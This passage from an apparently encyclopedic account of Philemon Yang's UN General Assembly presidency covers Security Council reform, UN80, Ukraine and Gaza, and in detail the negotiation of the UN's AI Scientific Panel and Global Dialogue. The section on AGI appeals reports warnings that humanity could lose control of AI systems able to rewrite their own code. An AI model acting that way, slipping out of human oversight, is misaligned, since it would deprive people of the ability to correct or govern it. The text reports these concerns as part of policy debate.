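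By September 2025 Africa had adopted a model for Security Council reform, the Caribbean Community had presented one and Liechtenstein had revised its own. Yang welcomed all three, but the African model had not yet reached the negotiations, and he could only hope that its backers would present it in the next session. The Council had not changed, and although Yang had helped the talks along, it is unclear how much of their progress would have happened without him.

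The second problem was the UN's accumulated mandates, the tasks member states give it through resolutions. In March 2025, when late and withheld payments had left the UN short of cash, Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative to make it work better. Yang held three briefings on the initiative and proposed an informal working group to review how the UN carries out its mandates.

The Assembly created the group a week before Yang left office, in one of its last decisions of the session. This was a clearer success than most of the signature events because member states acted on a proposal he had made. Whether the group was useful would only become clear during his successor's session.

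### Ukraine and Gaza

Wars that divided the member states made the unity Yang called for hard to achieve. On taking office, he urged the Assembly to give priority to resolving the conflicts in Gaza, Haiti and Ukraine.

The Assembly's main instrument was the emergency special session, which it can use when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The session on the occupied Palestinian territory opened in 1997 and has never formally closed. The Assembly has authorised its President to resume it when a member state asks, and the session met three times during Yang's year. An international conference on a two-state solution also met in July 2025 and was due to hold its closing session that September.

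The Assembly also resumed its emergency session on Ukraine and adopted two resolutions, which Yang described as calls for a just and lasting peace in line with the Charter. He did not give the vote counts on Ukraine or Gaza, or name the states that objected. Those counts would be the fairest test of his appeal for unity, since a resolution can pass even when many governments vote against it or abstain.

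Yang's closing speech suggests that the appeal had little effect on the fighting. He spoke of conflicts intensifying, and named Gaza, Haiti and Ukraine among them. It would be unfair to blame him for this, because the Assembly cannot order an army to stop. But what the warring governments were doing was far from his idea of states talking until they agreed.

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the Closing of the Seventy-Ninth Session*, Guterres said that Yang had presided with "wisdom, vision and skill" and had been a powerful voice for Africa. He also attributed the session's milestones to Yang's leadership, which is hard to reconcile with the powers of the office. A colleague's farewell speech is weak evidence of how well Yang ran the Assembly. Diplomats who negotiated under him, or observers outside the UN, would be better placed to judge.

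### Handover and return to Cameroon

The Assembly elected Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister, as Yang's successor on 2 June 2025, according to Mimi Mefo Info's *Germany's Annalena Baerbock Replaces Philemon Yang as UNGA President*. Yang closed the 79th session on 9 September, and Baerbock took the oath the same day. In his last speech, Yang welcomed the creation of two UN bodies on artificial intelligence, which the Assembly had agreed to in August.

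Yang was still Grand Chancellor of National Orders in Yaoundé. On 6 November 2025 Biya was sworn in for another seven-year term, and Yang took part in the ceremony at the presidential palace in that role. Bainkong (2025), in *State House*, reports that Yang spoke of his "great privilege and singular honour" before handing Biya the insignia of the Order of Valour, Cameroon's highest decoration. Biya, as Grand Master of the national orders, put the insignia on himself.

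## His statements on artificial intelligence and the UN bodies created in his session

### What Yang said about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor theme in Yang's speeches. He usually raised it when discussing the digital divide, the gap between people who have computers and internet access and those who do not.

Yang made his first and strongest statement on AI in his acceptance speech on 6 June 2024. He said that AI was magnifying opportunities and challenges so quickly that "even the most convinced followers of digitalization" wanted rigorous regulation. He said they wanted to keep humanity's fate out of "the hands of robots", whose slightest error could ruin it. This was the closest he came to voicing the worry that people might lose control of AI, but he attributed the call for regulation to others and did not say what rules he had in mind.

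By January 2025 his emphasis had moved to access. He briefed member states on his priorities on 14 January (UN News, *2025 agenda*, 2025). According to IISD, he told them that the AI Panel would help build a reliable base of scientific knowledge to close the digital divides. The connection is loose, because a trustworthy summary of research may help a government buy or regulate AI more sensibly but does not connect anyone to the internet. When an interviewer asked him about Africa's digital divide a few weeks later, in UN News' *Bridging the divide* (2025), he talked about computers, smartphones and a UN development programme, and did not mention AI.

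For World Press Freedom Day in May, Yang and the heads of three other UN bodies called on governments to address the challenges and opportunities of new technologies, according to the United Nations' *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson of the President* (2025). He also recorded a video message for an event on AI and press freedom that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, held in Brussels on 7 May.

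The same day, he spoke in person at the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. Yang (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly*, named misinformation and the rapid growth of AI as "just two of the many concerns". He said societies faced a stark choice. They could make technology deliver equally for everyone or "hoard that potential for the advantage of a privileged few". He asked for investment in policy and regulation, but did not explain what worried him about AI's growth.

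In June 2025 a member of his staff read his address to a consultation on the information society, which covered the digital divide but did not mention AI. A July notice to journalists from his office, the United Nations' *At General Assembly, Member States strive to enhance global governance* (2025), took a more alarmed tone, warning that AI risks were "proliferating", again without examples. In his closing speech on 9 September, according to the prepared United Nations text, he welcomed the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue in one sentence of French, right after a line about reducing digital divides.

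The dangers Yang named were machines making decisions for people, errors in those decisions, and a few countries or companies keeping the benefits. He mentioned misinformation alongside AI without saying that one caused the other. In these statements he did not mention autonomous weapons, surveillance, AI-assisted cyberattacks or jobs lost to AI. These omissions may reflect his office more than his opinions. A President speaks for 193 governments, most of them in developing countries, and they agree about unequal access more readily than about any of the other issues.

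### From the Global Digital Compact to a draft

Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, traces both bodies to the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that had recommended a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue. Yang did not originate either proposal. Member states accepted both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted with the Pact for the Future in September 2024, but they left the details for later.

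The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact. The United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session* dates their appointment to 10 September 2024, Yang's first day. The talks were almost over by then, so Yang was presumably renewing an appointment his predecessor had made.

On 8 November 2024, Yang appointed Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain as co-facilitators to work out the terms of the two bodies. They consulted member states in January and February, held one session for outside groups, and on 28 February published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized what they had heard.

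That paper describes a more active AI Panel than the one that exists. The Panel would have done horizon scanning, given early warnings about fast-moving technologies and started its own research on what countries lacked. Negotiators had removed all of this by August. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies, has the Panel synthesise and analyse "existing research", so it can report dangers that other researchers have found but has no mandate to look for them itself. That was probably the most damaging cut in the negotiations, because the technology changes so fast.

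### How the text changed

The first full draft appeared on 19 March. Governments then argued mainly over who would choose the Panel's members and what results, if any, the Dialogue would produce beyond discussion.

| Text | Who chooses the Panel | What follows from the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
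| Revision 1, 15 May | A 20-member committee, half from the Secretary-General and half elected by states | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt, in years when the Dialogue meets in New York |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40 people; Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
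| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, with at most two members per affiliation | A declaration that states would negotiate |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

In the zero draft of the resolution, the 20 experts would have run the work and the 40 advisers would have contributed to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy. The first revision merged the two groups but added a "Plenary on AI", a new organ of the Assembly that would meet twice a year and elect half of the appointment committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The second revision dropped both the committee and the plenary.

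The third revision required disclosure of conflicts of interest and barred UN employees from the Panel. It also stated that the resolution did not cover military AI, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes.

By 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez, thought the text was finished. In a letter that day (Chan Valverde, 2025), they put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which means that a text stands unless a government objects before the deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government presumably objected, because a fifth revision followed and the final text differs in substance from the fourth.

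The fourth revision removed the limit on Panel members of one nationality and an instruction to give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments. The final text restored both, so states regained some influence over the selection.

The other concerns the Dialogue, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls it the most significant change from the fourth revision. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations to agree on common understandings, which will feed into the review of the Compact. These consultations replace the negotiation of a declaration on AI governance by states. CADE adds that the earlier plan for a full resolution had been contentious. Every version from the third revision on asked governments to commit to less.

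Yang formally submitted the draft on 18 August, according to UN General Assembly records, and circulated it to member states with a letter. Putting the President's name on a text negotiated by co-facilitators is a common formality. The Assembly adopted the draft without a vote on 26 August as resolution 79/325.

The United States could have forced a recorded vote on the AI resolution but let it pass without one. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

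Most of the credit for the agreement belongs to the two ambassadors. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) calls their leadership key to the consensus, though Spain had an interest in saying so. The Group of 77 (2025), the main bloc of developing countries, also thanked them for "tireless efforts", and the official timetable shows that they led a dozen meetings with member states between January and June. Yang picked them, submitted their text and wrote to governments on 29 August about the launch of the Dialogue. He may have pressed delegations in private, but there is no public sign that he shaped the wording.

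### What the two bodies may do

The AI Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. Under the resolution, they may:

- publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs on particular themes
- set up working groups and consult outside experts informally
- brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views

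The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe how likely a harm is or how well a safeguard works, but it cannot tell governments which laws to pass. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to inspect AI companies or demand data from them.

The AI Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss AI governance. Its topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, but the meeting makes no rules.

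Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither has a guaranteed budget. The Secretary-General has to find staff for them "within existing resources", and anything more depends on voluntary contributions. The Assembly can reconsider both when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

The Secretary-General had the most important task, running an open call for candidates and recommending the 40 members. The President of the Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs, but Yang's term ended two weeks after the resolution passed, so his successor, Baerbock, appointed the first pair.

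### Criticism of the resolution

Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who runs an AI company, called the resolution a milestone but doubted that it would include the people it was supposed to. He wrote that the co-facilitators invited civil society, academics and industry only twice in eight months of talks, for a couple of hours each time. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* largely supports his account, listing two sessions for outside groups, on 18 February and 2 April, the second only an information session. He does not mention that organisations could also send written comments for three weeks in February, though the first draft did not exist until March.

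His other main worry was political interference. Iran had said that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and he reported that other governments quietly agreed. He also objected to the limit of two members per nationality, because it could exclude leading researchers while powerful states went on influencing appointments behind the scenes. This objection is weaker, because many leading AI researchers come from a handful of countries. Without a limit, those countries could have filled much of the Panel, and developing countries would have had little reason to trust it.

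He was right that the resolution puts off the question of money. The Group of 77 had wanted strong commitments to help poorer countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, but the resolution instead encourages UN agencies to take the two bodies' work into account. Speaking for the group at the adoption, Iraq's delegate said nobody should mistake its "considerable flexibility" for giving up on that priority. The European Union, which had cared most about the Panel's scientific independence, was more satisfied.

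### Appeals about artificial general intelligence

On 9 September 2024, the day before Yang took office, the Millennium Project, a futures research group, sent him an open letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. *Open letter to the President of UNGA for Governance of the Transition* (2024) had 230 signatories from politics, business and research. They warned that many unregulated AGI systems could be on the internet within the decade, and that humanity could lose control of systems able to rewrite their own code. They asked for a special session of the Assembly on AGI, which they hoped would start work on a UN convention on AI. The convention could then lead to a specialised agency.

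A second appeal reached the President's office in 2025. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former holders of the post, had convened an expert panel on AGI. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel formally submitted its report to the President of the Assembly. It made four main recommendations:

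- a General Assembly session devoted to AGI
- a global observatory
- a system for certifying that AGI is safe
- consideration of a UN convention and an international agency

The two appeals were connected. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, chaired the expert panel, and its proposals largely repeat the letter's. The second appeal still carried more weight because it came through Yang's predecessors.

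Yang is not known to have answered either one publicly. He may have replied privately, since the Millennium Project said in May 2025 that discussions about carrying out the report were under way but did not say who was taking part. He could not have granted the main request, a special session, on his own, because the UN Charter requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states. He could have held an informal debate on AGI, as he did on small arms and child labour, but his signature events did not include one.

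The campaign continued without him in March 2026, when another open letter, addressed to Baerbock, Guterres and the co-chairs of the new AI Panel, called for the same special session (Club of Rome, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, 2026).

### The Panel's appointment and the first Dialogue

The consensus of August 2025 ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's list of 40 names. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 member states did not vote.

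The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle AI. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Washington would also "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Neither body has authority to regulate, so this objection applies more to what they might become. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted the vote and argued that well-governed AI could improve health care and education in developing countries.

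The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres answered that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. That shows there was real competition, but a review inside the UN system is unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the UN. Ukraine supported the Panel but said that the expert Russia had nominated helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised the kind of conflict of interest that the resolution tells candidates to disclose.

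The Panel chose Bengio, who had also worked on the AGI report, and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They briefed the Assembly in June 2026. The members' terms had begun on 12 February, less than five months before the Dialogue at which they were due to report, and their first report was preliminary.

The AI Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). The organisers spoke of thousands of participants and more than a thousand written contributions, a much wider hearing than outside groups got while the co-facilitators drafted the resolution. The task of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is harder because it involves finding common understandings that governments will accept.
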